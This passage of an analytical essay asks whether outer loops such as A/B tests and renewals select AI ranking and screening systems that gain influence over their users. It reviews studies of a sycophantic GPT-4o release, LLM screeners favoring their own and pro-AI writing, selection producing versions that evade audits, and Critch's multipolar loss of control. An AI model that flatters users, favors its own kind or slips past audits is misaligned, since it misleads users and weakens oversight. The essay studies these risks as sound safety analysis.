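This worked in both tests, reducing the unwanted behavior almost to its level under ordinary training. Ten learners with copying after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning runs, the method prevented lasting cooperation.

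The method failed in the recommender simulation. Under population-based training, it made no clear difference to how much the users changed. Without the outer loop, it mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies diverge. A recommender that has adapted to one group of users may be wrong for the next.

The firms could try the same thing by rotating versions A, B and C among themselves every year. Managers picked by C would then often vote on A or B, so C would gain no advantage from having picked them. This would remove the selection between versions, but the screener's total share would keep growing if these managers vote for the screener whatever its version. Rotation could also fail as it did in the simulation, since a version that has adjusted to a hospital's applicants may do badly at a bank.

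### When an A/B test acts as an outer loop

Few firms train their products by copying the best of a thousand learners, but many run A/B tests. These tests compare live models, so they can reward steering. Whether they do depends on how long each test runs and how it divides people into groups.

Which screener a test favors depends first on the test's length. Suppose half of the firms get the screener that predicts 0, half get the one that predicts 0.25, and the variance responds only after a year. In the first year the variance is 1 for both groups, so the losses are 1 and 1.0625. From the second year on, they are 1 and 0.9375. A one-year test therefore favors predicting 0, a two-year test produces a tie, and only a longer test favors steering.

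*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive language models, describes a similar delay. Users who have learned that a model is bad at a task stop asking for it, and they may not notice when a new version does it well. Suppose the new version is 0.4 points better at the task on some quality scale. Nobody asks for the task for three weeks, and in the fourth week it makes up 20% of requests. By the paper's formula, the average effect is $0.4 \times 0.2 / 4 = 0.02$ points over four weeks, and zero over the first three. A short test can therefore miss a real improvement, just as it can miss the benefits of steering.

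This seems to conflict with the finding that *short* intervals made learners cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. But there the payoff came one round later, and each learner stayed in the environment that its own past moves had shaped, even when the outer loop copied others after every step. In a new A/B test, the platform usually assigns users at random, so both versions start with the same mix of users, whichever version served them before. Like context swapping, this breaks the correlation between a version and its surroundings, so only effects that appear during the test can affect the result.

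How the test divides people matters just as much. Suppose the vendor assigns individual applicants to the two versions, and every firm hires people through both. The firms respond to the average prediction, which is 0.125, so the variance is 0.9375 for everybody. The version that predicts 0 has a loss of 0.9375, and the one that predicts 0.25 has a loss of 1. The first version wins because it benefits from the second version's effect on the firms without the extra error that comes from predicting 0.25. Once the vendor uses the winning version for everyone, the loss rises to 1, whereas it would have been 0.9375 with the other version.

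Shared training data can let the two groups affect each other even when no person belongs to both. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a recommender that shows more new content. Its users' clicks produce data about that content, and the competing recommender trains on the same data. Each version's result then depends partly on what the other version recommended. Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias" and find that it affected the estimates in a large test on a global recommender system.

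Brennan and colleagues simulate three remedies: assigning whole clusters of users together, keeping each version's training data separate, and dividing the content as well as the users. All three reduce the bias, but they have drawbacks, such as leaving each version with less data to learn from. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* likewise describes full isolation as often infeasible.

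This work limits what one can infer from Krueger and colleagues' result. Their outer loop gave every learner its own copy of the environment, which a platform can seldom do. In an ordinary A/B test, versions that share data also share some of the benefits of steering, so the test rewards steering less. Isolating the versions better reduces this bias and measures more accurately what each would do if everyone used it. That measurement includes whatever a version would gain by changing people, so correcting the bias could reveal an incentive that it had hidden.

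A test's ability to detect a ranker's effect also depends on how the effect comes about. If the ranker changes a member's own habits, the change stays with that member, and a long enough test that assigns individual members to groups can detect it. If the ranker changes what creators post, both groups see the new posts, so the test detects much less of the effect.

In the screener's outer loop, unusually, each version's effects mostly return to that version, because it stays at a firm for a year or more and the managers it picked vote there. The exception is when the vendor pools the firms' records for retraining. But there are only three versions and one round of renewals a year, and Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent copying before the incentive showed up reliably. A social media feed, by contrast, runs many quick tests, but their effects leak between groups.

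### Easier data and greater influence

Even a loop that steers may not be gaining influence. In the recommender simulation, one user arrives at every step, so the recommender makes the same number of decisions whether it has ten types of user or one. The experiment could therefore show users changing but not the recommender being used more.

Outside a simulation, steering toward easier data could reduce a system's influence. Suppose the screener decides 20 of every 100 hires. Fifteen are at firms where its predictions of who will stay are right 80% of the time, and five are at firms where they are right 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If it drives the second group away, its accuracy rises to 80%, but it now decides only 15 of every 100 hires. An outer loop that scored versions by accuracy would give the version that did this a higher score.

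Steering uses influence, because a model can change the data only if people react to its predictions. Performative power therefore limits how much a firm can gain by steering. But using influence one year doesn't necessarily increase it the next. In the screener example, moving the prediction from 0 to 0.25 makes lengths of stay more alike but doesn't change the number of hires that the screener decides.

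The two combine when the score depends on use. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, so we can replace prediction error with contract renewals. Learning then means giving the current managers shortlists they like, and steering means changing who the managers are. Managers picked by C are more likely to favor it, so C can win more renewals if its picks become managers, even if its shortlists are slightly worse.

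Retraining would not respond to a version's influence on who becomes a manager. The firms' choice among versions could, but only if that influence takes effect soon enough. If new hires take three years to become managers and the firms drop the less popular versions after one year, a version that gives up a little quality to place future managers will be dropped before any of them can vote.

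## What deployed ranking and screening systems show

In the screener example, every link from shortlists to votes to contracts is an assumption. In real systems, each link has to be measured. Researchers have measured fairly well how much ranking systems change what people do. They know less about whether those changes lead people to use the systems more, as the growth claim requires, and even less about why firms keep one version and drop another.

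### Swapping search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the order of search results affects clicks. They couldn't change Google's ranking, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before participants saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random between leaving the page alone and making a small change, such as swapping the first and second results. Participants who repeated a search got the same arrangement. An early trial found no sign that users noticed the changes.

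The experiment had 85 participants and ran from September 2023 to January 2024. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start, and removed clicks that the extension couldn't identify reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google. Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, it got 24%, a drop of about 44%. When the extension moved it to third place, it lost more than half its clicks.

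This is strong evidence of influence because the swaps were random and people were doing their ordinary searches. It is also a lower bound, since Google could make much larger changes. But larger changes can drive people away. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general. However, the Commission's decision reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The new experiment's results for Bing are much less certain because they come from only about 600 searches.

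Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so a search engine that learned only from raw clicks would tend to keep its current order. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the orders they tried as close to performatively stable. Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, which suggests that Google's order still reflects relevance to some extent.

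None of this shows that Google's influence is growing. The analysis assumes that changing one search doesn't affect what people do in later searches, so we can't learn from it whether a person who clicks the top result today will use Google more next month.

### Experiments on social media feeds

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took consenting Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed for three months around the 2020 US election and showed them the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

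The ranked feed therefore keeps people on the platform longer, which gives the ranker more posts to order. This is closer to the growth claim than anything in the search experiment. In LinkedIn's A/B test, members also spent more time on the feed with the new ranker. But a one-time increase is different from continuing growth. Suppose a new ranker raises daily use from 30 minutes to 36 in its first week, and use then stays at 36 for years. The ranker has more influence than its predecessor, but its past choices aren't increasing that influence further.

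A ranker's past choices can also affect what people see after they turn it off, so its influence can last without the system being used more. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching away from it had no comparable effect. Their explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed.

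Feedback can also reduce a system's use. When a recommender predicts a group's interests badly, people in that group get less relevant recommendations and engage less, so the system has less data about them and continues to predict badly (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). A platform's recommender could therefore gain influence over one group while losing it over another.

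### Narrower choices in simulated loops

Platforms rarely give outsiders years of data on what happens after each retraining, so researchers often simulate the loop. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of shopping or listening with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly.

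In the simulation, the "adoption rate" is the share of choices people make from the recommender's list of 20 items. They make the rest on their own. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each setup five times.

They measured how unevenly each person's choices were spread, using the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2d^2\bar{w}}$$

Here $w_i$ is how many times the person has chosen item $i$, $d$ is the number of different items they have chosen, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number of times they chose each. Someone who plays four artists five times each has a Gini of 0, while someone who plays one artist 17 times and three others once each has a Gini of 0.6.

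The average Gini rose over the two years at every adoption rate, including 0, so people's choices became less diverse even when nobody followed a recommendation. The simulated people narrow their own choices because, when they choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are generally popular and another 40% are ones they have often chosen before. The fall in diversity over time is therefore weak evidence about what recommenders do.

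Comparing adoption rates is more informative, and the results are mixed. On Last.fm, the more often people followed recommendations, the more diverse their listening became. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was mild, but purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. With the same recommender, for example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86%.

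These results measure diversity, not whether the recommender gains influence. Barlacchi and colleagues fix the adoption rate for the whole run and take the number of purchases from the real data, so the recommender's share of decisions can't grow. At a rate of 0.2, it determines about 20 of every 100 purchases in both the first month and the last, however narrow people's tastes become. The recommender's share couldn't grow in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues either.

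Testing the growth claim would require letting the adoption rate depend on users' experience. People who liked last month's recommendations might follow more of them this month, while people who were bored might stop. Narrower choices could then increase or decrease influence.

### Language models that prefer their own writing

Many employers now use large language models to screen applicants, and many applicants use the same models to write their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favors its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common and had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each of nine models then compared a summary it had written with the human one and chose the better.

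After the researchers adjusted for measures of writing quality, the larger models showed a "self-preference" of 67% to 82%. This is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the other one, so 82% means it chose its own about 91 times in 100. The researchers also compared three models' choices with human readers' judgments, and the models tended to choose their own summaries even when the readers thought the human-written one was better.

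The results were much weaker when both summaries came from language models. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points, but GPT-4o also favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When human readers' judgments were the standard of quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

The evaluators also saw only the two summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real screening by showing evaluators the applicant's CV as well. It used cover letters instead of summaries, and none were written by humans, so it is not an exact replication. Eleven models wrote 5,500 letters for 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10.

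With the CV available, the strongest self-preference was only 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. For comparison, scores based on the CV alone differed by an average of 2.25 points between well-matched and moderately matched candidates. The choice of model to write the letter could still matter in close cases. In the worst combination of writing models, about 8% of well-matched candidates lost out to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters. Much of this effect comes from preferences the evaluators share. For example, they all tended to give lower scores to letters from two models small enough to run on a laptop.

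The two teams also suggest different mechanisms. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognize their own writing, since earlier work found that models better at this also showed more self-preference. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the preference to ordinary features of the letters, such as readability and how closely they match the job advertisement, and find little evidence of a further "fingerprint". If they are right, the evaluator favors a style that its own letters happen to have, just as Sober's toy selects small balls that happen to be green.

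Some of the measured self-preference may come from evaluators' uncertainty rather than a preference for their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers on self-preference and compared their results with similar judgments in which the evaluator's own answer wasn't an option. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the effect, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This average doesn't show how much of the effect in résumé screening is real, but it is a good reason to be careful with the larger figures. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports no detectable advantage for a model's own writing in data from an earlier study of whether language models favor each other's text.

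The evidence is fairly strong that models prefer model-written text to human text, but weak that they prefer their *own* text to another model's. This matters for the selection claim because a general preference for model-written text would also help competing products.

### From preference to wider use

Even a strong self-preference wouldn't by itself give a screener more influence. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and 30 of them use the same model that the firm uses for screening. The screener shortlists 20 people, and applicants who use its model are 40% more likely to be chosen than the others. They get 7.5 of the 20 places on average, instead of 6. The self-preference changes who gets shortlisted, but not how many places the screener fills.

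Xu and colleagues simulated a similar process in 24 occupations, with ten résumés competing for four interviews. Candidates who used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who submitted human-written summaries. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that repeated hiring rounds could cause "lock-in", where the dominant model's style becomes standard among applicants. If that happened, more people might pay for the model as a writing tool, but the screener's share of hiring decisions could stay the same. The shortlisting advantage would also disappear once every applicant used the model.

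For self-preference to increase the screener's share, at least four more things would have to happen:

1. The advantage survives the interviews and changes whom the firm hires.
2. The people hired gain a say over the firm's software and favor wider use of AI.
3. They favor this screener over competing ones.
4. The firm gives the screener more decisions as a result, and would not have done so anyway.

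Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, provide some evidence on the second step. They first tested whether applicants' attitudes to AI affect screeners' choices. They had a language model rewrite the introductions of 566 real résumés to sound trusting, neutral or skeptical toward AI, or not to mention it. The skeptical versions were professional in tone and emphasized checking AI's work and leaving decisions to people. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

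All seven models favored the trusting version over the skeptical one. GPT-4o favored it by about 81 percentage points, which would be roughly nine choices out of ten if there were no ties. But trust wasn't always an advantage, since Gemini 3 Flash favored the neutral version over the trusting one by 34 points. When the models compared different candidates, these effects were limited relative to those of differences in qualifications.

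The researchers then had GPT-4o play the members of company boards. All members of a board shared one of the four attitudes. The boards voted on 154 proposals, some sound and some with a serious flaw. Some proposals would hand executive decisions to AI agents, and others were about ordinary business.

| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Extra support for handing decisions to AI |
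|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | +15.8 points |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | +17.1 points |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | +0.6 points |
| Skeptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | −5.4 points |

The last column is the approval rate for proposals to hand decisions to AI minus the rate for ordinary proposals. The trusting boards were slightly less favorable to AI than the neutral ones. So if a screener like this made a firm more willing to hand decisions to AI, it would probably do so by keeping skeptics out rather than by picking enthusiasts.

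This is the closest any of these studies comes to the managers' votes in the screener example. But GPT-4o played the "board members" and was told which attitude to take, so the result may show how it portrays a trusting executive. Nobody was hired or promoted, and real boards contain people who disagree. The proposals were also about AI agents in general, so approving them wouldn't necessarily benefit the screener that picked the board. Competitors could gain just as much, as when C's managers vote for the screener whatever its version.

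Firms could also use a screener less if it favors AI-written text. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's analysis of the job site Freelancer.com, which found that written applications lost their value as evidence of ability once many applicants used AI, and that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. A firm that noticed its hires getting worse might blame the screener and return to interviews and work samples.

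### Choosing versions by approval

Language-model screeners differ in whom they favor, so firms have different versions to select among. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Racial bias reversed direction in later generations, and the models from 2024 onward either favored women or showed no gender gap. A vendor that updates its model could therefore change who gets hired without meaning to. But the audit didn't include data on employers' choices, so it can't show whether those differences affected which models they kept.

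A case at OpenAI shows more of how a company chooses between versions, though it involves a chatbot rather than a ranking or screening system. The company was selecting for users' approval. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI (2025) explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

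During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI also compared versions in A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The ratings are part of the inner loop and the A/B tests are part of the outer loop, so both loops could favor a version that pleased people.

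Most of OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted, and that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

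This is good evidence that selecting for approval can favor a trait nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about influence. People may use a chatbot more if it flatters them, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that use rose, or that the company kept the version because of higher use. The reversal also fits Boudry's comparison with breeding, because people saw a trait they disliked and removed the version that had it, despite its good ratings and test results.

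Restoring an old version doesn't test the adaptation claim either. OpenAI could test it by removing the thumbs-up ratings from training while still choosing versions by A/B tests. If flattery then became common again because users preferred flattering versions, the loop would have selected for approval by another route. To test for *influence*, OpenAI would also have to measure how much people relied on each version.

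None of these studies tests the selection or adaptation claim directly. The search and feed experiments change the ranking and measure what people do, but they don't track which rankers stay in use as a result. The hiring studies compare models' choices but don't observe whether firms renew the models' contracts. A direct test of the selection claim would need something like the earlier experiment with equally accurate versions of the screener, but run with real employers for long enough to see which versions they renewed.

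### Whether language-model screeners are agency-free

The screener in the example only predicts who will stay, as do many real products of the older kind. Most feed rankers similarly predict clicks, purchases or viewing time. De Pasquale and colleagues note that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which could learn to plan for later engagement, are still largely experimental. It is therefore fairly safe to treat the typical ranker as agency-free, provided that the loop is defined to exclude the company's staff.

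It is less safe to assume that a language model used for screening has no plan of its own. The model that scores an applicant's letter can also write a detailed plan for persuading a firm to buy more software. That ability doesn't mean the model has such a plan itself, but we can no longer rule it out just by looking at what the screener was trained to predict, as we could in the example.

A preference for a certain style, or for applicants who sound modern, would be enough to explain the models' choices in the hiring experiments without such a plan. Xu and colleagues asked the models only to pick the stronger summary, and Mao and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning.

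Labels naming a text's supposed author can also sway language models. Pagan and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and others in which such labels shifted models' preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who had written the text. Claude favored text labeled as its own, but Gemini favored text falsely labeled as Claude's, which is hard to explain as an attempt by Gemini to increase its own influence.

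This matters most for the rerouting test, in which the renewal vote moves from managers to recruiters. The original screener read only résumés, but a language model might learn about the vote from the firm's instructions or a document attached to the job, and change its shortlists the same day. If a loop with such a screener began to win renewal in a new way, the cause could be selection among versions or planning within one of them.

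A firm could try to separate these by keeping one version of the model fixed and adding a sentence to its instructions saying that recruiters will vote on whether to renew it. If the shortlists then included more future recruiters, the model would be using that information. But the sentence might only have implied that the firm values recruiting experience, so the firm should also try a sentence about a vote on another company's payroll software. If the model favored recruiters just as much in that case, the shift would not be evidence that it was trying to keep its own contract.

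## What difference the attribution makes for safety

If the firms want to stop the screener's share of hires from growing, they have to decide what to change and how long to keep checking afterwards. Both decisions depend on which of the three claims they accept.

| Claim accepted | What to do | What to expect once the known route closes | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | Find the causal path and remove it | The share stops rising, then stays flat or falls | The share rises as fast as before |
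| Selection | Also change what renewals reward, and track which versions spread | Growth stops at first, but a version that gains influence by another path may spread later | Versions spread or disappear regardless of the influence they gain |
| Adaptation | Also repeat the test over many rounds, closing each new path | Growth resumes by a path that the loop was not using before | No new path appears, although versions that could use one were on offer |

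Someone who accepts only the growth claim can stop work when the share stops rising. The selection claim is a reason to keep looking. If firms have been keeping versions because of the influence those versions gain, they may continue after the managers lose their votes, and the next version they keep may gain influence in another way.

How soon this happens depends on how much the versions differ and how often firms replace them. Suppose a new version, D, passes more future recruiters, who send the screener more openings. D starts with 2% of the screener's decisions, and the ratio of its decisions to the other versions' grows by half each year. D makes about 6% of the decisions after three years, which is easy to overlook, and about 54% after ten. If a platform compared versions every week, and each comparison had the same effect as a year in this example, D would reach 54% in ten weeks.

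If the adaptation claim is true, one successful fix is little evidence that the problem is solved. The firms would also have to close the recruiters' path, watch for a third path, and budget for several years of this work.

None of the three claims predicts foresight or concealment. A loop without a planning component cannot prepare for a rule change or behave well only while auditors are watching. But selection can produce something that looks like concealment. If the firms drop every version whose measured share exceeds a limit, the survivors may include one that influences hiring in ways nobody counts, such as through "advisory" scores that recruiters nearly always follow. That version survives because the audit happened to miss its influence. Auditors can reduce this risk by periodically changing what they measure, without searching the software for a motive.

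### Taking away the managers' votes

The firms could start by excluding managers hired through the screener from votes on its future. At a firm where version C picked six of the ten managers, the vote goes in C's favor about 65% of the time. If only the other four vote, each with a 30% chance of favoring C, and C needs three votes, the chance falls to about 8%.

To learn from this, the firms should introduce the rule at a random half of their sites. A smaller electorate might itself change the results, so a few of the other sites could exclude the same number of managers by lottery. If the vendor retrains on records from all the sites, they will still affect each other through the shared data, as Brennan and colleagues found in tests of recommenders.

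Over the next three renewal cycles, the firms should record:

- the share of hires the screener decides, at sites with and without the new rule
- how many openings each manager sends to the screener
- each version's share of the decisions, along with its price and accuracy
- which jobs the people picked by each version go on to hold, especially jobs in recruiting and purchasing
- every deliberate change by the vendor or the firms, such as a discount or a new sales campaign, with its date

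At 16% growth a year, the share at sites without the rule would go from 23.2 to 26.9, 31.2 and 36.2. If the share at the other sites stays near 23 for all three cycles, the votes probably caused the growth. If it stays at 23 for two cycles and then climbs to 26, and most of the increase comes from a version whose picks became recruiters, that is some evidence of adaptation.

Managers who can't vote can still send the screener their vacancies. The record of openings shows whether they were already doing this before the rule changed. If they were, the growth had two routes from the start, and continued growth by the remaining route isn't adaptation, though without the record it would likely be mistaken for it.

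Three flat cycles would not rule out adaptation, because version D would still be making only 6% of the decisions. The firms could then stop checking every site, but they should keep recording which versions are spreading.

### Hold-out groups

A hold-out group is a set of cases in which nobody uses the system. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes hold-out groups for medical risk scores, which change their own training data much as the screener does. One such score estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If women with high scores take aspirin and stay well, their records look like those of women at low risk. A score retrained on those records could then lead doctors to stop treating women like them.

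Retraining until the score settles doesn't solve the problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a person whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, because a score of 30% leads to mild treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is correct, but it doesn't show how much the person needs the full treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that doctors treat some patients without calculating a score, and that the next version of the score be fitted only to data from those patients. If the group is too small, the new score will be inaccurate. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the combined harm from these two problems can be made to grow only as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the harm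 is four times as large, so the harm per patient halves. They argue that refusing to leave anyone unscored is often the less ethical choice, because the score then becomes inaccurate for everybody.

The firms could similarly fill a random 5% of their openings without the screener. This would work less well than in medicine, because a hospital can find out what happened to every patient in the group, whereas a firm learns only about the applicants it hired. The recruiters' choices would therefore still affect the records, even with the screener's removed.

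Such a hold-out also affects only the inner loop. The vendor gets cleaner data for retraining, but managers picked for the other 95% of openings still vote. Measuring how much the screener's own choices increase its use would require some whole firms to have people choose who fills every opening for several years, while the screener remained available. Few firms would volunteer for that, and some of their managers would come from companies that had used the screener to hire them.

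### Renewing on results

The firms could instead take the decision away from managers and renew the screener based on results. They need a result that the screener can improve only by picking better people. A result it couldn't affect at all would contain no information about how well it works.

Retention doesn't quite qualify, because managers influence how long new hires stay, and managers picked by C may get on better with other people picked by C. A safer measure would be a work sample from each new hire after a year, graded by an outside assessor who doesn't know who or what selected the person. The managers' opinion of the software then has no direct effect on the decision.

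This makes comparisons between versions less precise. If C fills 40 jobs at a firm and 75% of those people pass, the pass rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so one firm can't reliably detect a five-point difference between versions. The firms would have to pool their results. Selection would also continue under the new rule, and after enough rounds it could favor versions that pick people who are good at work samples but mediocre at the job.

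Someone must also decide which standards the assessor should apply. If the screener has changed managers' ideas of a good employee, using their present standards rewards that change, while using their old ones ignores anything they have learned since. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem formally for AI systems that can change the preferences people judge them by. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. An outside assessor therefore makes the renewal decision harder to sway but doesn't provide a neutral standard.

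### Path-specific objectives

A more precise remedy leaves the causal path in place but gives no credit for effects that travel along it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for "delicate state", meaning parts of the world where a goal is hard to write down and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political views are one example. Another is a performance measure that someone else relies on, which is roughly what the managers' votes are.

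Let $a$ be an action, $\bar a$ a default action and $Z$ the delicate state. The training procedure scores the action by

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

This is the utility of taking action $a$ if the delicate state $Z$ were what it would have been under the default. It includes everything the action achieves except by changing $Z$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. If the score treats the person as still standing on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. Yet if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the delicate state, here the person's position, without having an incentive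 to change it.

For the screener, the delicate state would be the managers' opinion of the software. C can expect six votes when six of the ten managers are its own picks, but it could expect only three if people had hired all ten. If firms compared versions by the votes each could expect from managers hired by people, C would get no credit for changing who votes, but a version could still improve its score by producing better shortlists.

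The estimate is hard to get. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify these quantities without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step. A good hire might raise the firm's profits and also become a manager who votes for C, and the score should count the profits but not the vote. Nobody can observe the same person both becoming a manager and not becoming one, so the firms would have to simulate promotions and votes, and errors in the simulation would become errors in the score.

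Removing the incentive may also leave the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the news recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the delicate state. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping led to more drift in the end. But interests still drifted under their method, because drift is built into the simulation and even random recommendations changed users' interests. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects nobody is aiming for are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove.

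So path-specific scoring is better suited to selection than to growth. It could stop firms from favoring C *because* C wins supporters. But if people who like the software also happen to stay longer, the retrained screener will keep picking them, and its share could keep rising.

Farquhar and colleagues also chose not to restrict one kind of influence in their simulation, loyalty, meaning how often users come back. They did not treat it as delicate because they see nothing wrong with earning it through good service, and their method had no appreciable effect on it. Anyone worried about how much people use a system would have to decide how much of that loyalty to count as delicate, because the method does not determine this.

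### Estimating effects before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest predicting how a recommender will change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compare the result with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. A safe shift could be, for example, no change, or the change that would happen if users saw random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

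Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next choice. The long-term recommender also changed users' preferences much more. It did worse, 6.33 against 9.69, on a combined score that also counts how well the recommendations would suit users whose preferences had changed only in the trusted ways. When the other two parts of that score were added to its training objective, its engagement fell to 5.28, but its combined score rose to 16.05.

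The short-sighted recommender is the most relevant case for agency-free loops because it moved users in the same direction as the long-term recommender, though less strongly, without planning ahead. A vendor therefore shouldn't skip this kind of check just because its product can't plan.

These scores come from training on the simulated users themselves. A company would instead have to train and test on its own model of its users, which makes the estimates less reliable. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the unpenalized recommender's estimated score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. Its estimated score was still well below the penalized one's, so the check might catch the worse of two versions while understating how bad it is.

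They also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they warn that real users are more complicated. Predictions for a new recommender should be better if the records come from many different past recommenders. The screener has had only three versions, so a vendor would have little basis for predicting who would become managers under a very different fourth version. The vendor could still use the method to flag a version for a small trial.

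### When replacing one part isn't enough

All these remedies apply to a particular screener. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that some processes continue no matter which system or person carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay behind.

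Critch's more serious example is an economy in which companies automate because their competitors do. In one version of the story, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. Both end with companies that people no longer control and that use up resources people need to survive. He attributes this to a control loop, competitive pressure, which removes slower ways of producing things no matter who uses them. Making one company's AI safer doesn't remove that pressure, so he also recommends reducing it, for example through agreements between competitors.

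He doesn't think such a process is an agent, and says that calling it one would cause more confusion than it is worth. In a comment, tkgilbert says the idea applies when roles and market structure explain the important decisions better than the choices of particular firms do.

Applying this argument to the screener requires distinguishing the influence of one product from the influence of screening software in general. Suppose the firms ban the screener when it decides 23 of every 100 hires. If they still have to hire quickly to keep up with their rivals, they may buy another product that, two years later, decides 20 of every 100. The ban would then have ended the first screener's influence but barely reduced the influence of screening software. So Critch's argument supports the idea that a process can keep replacing its parts, but it doesn't show that any one part keeps its influence.

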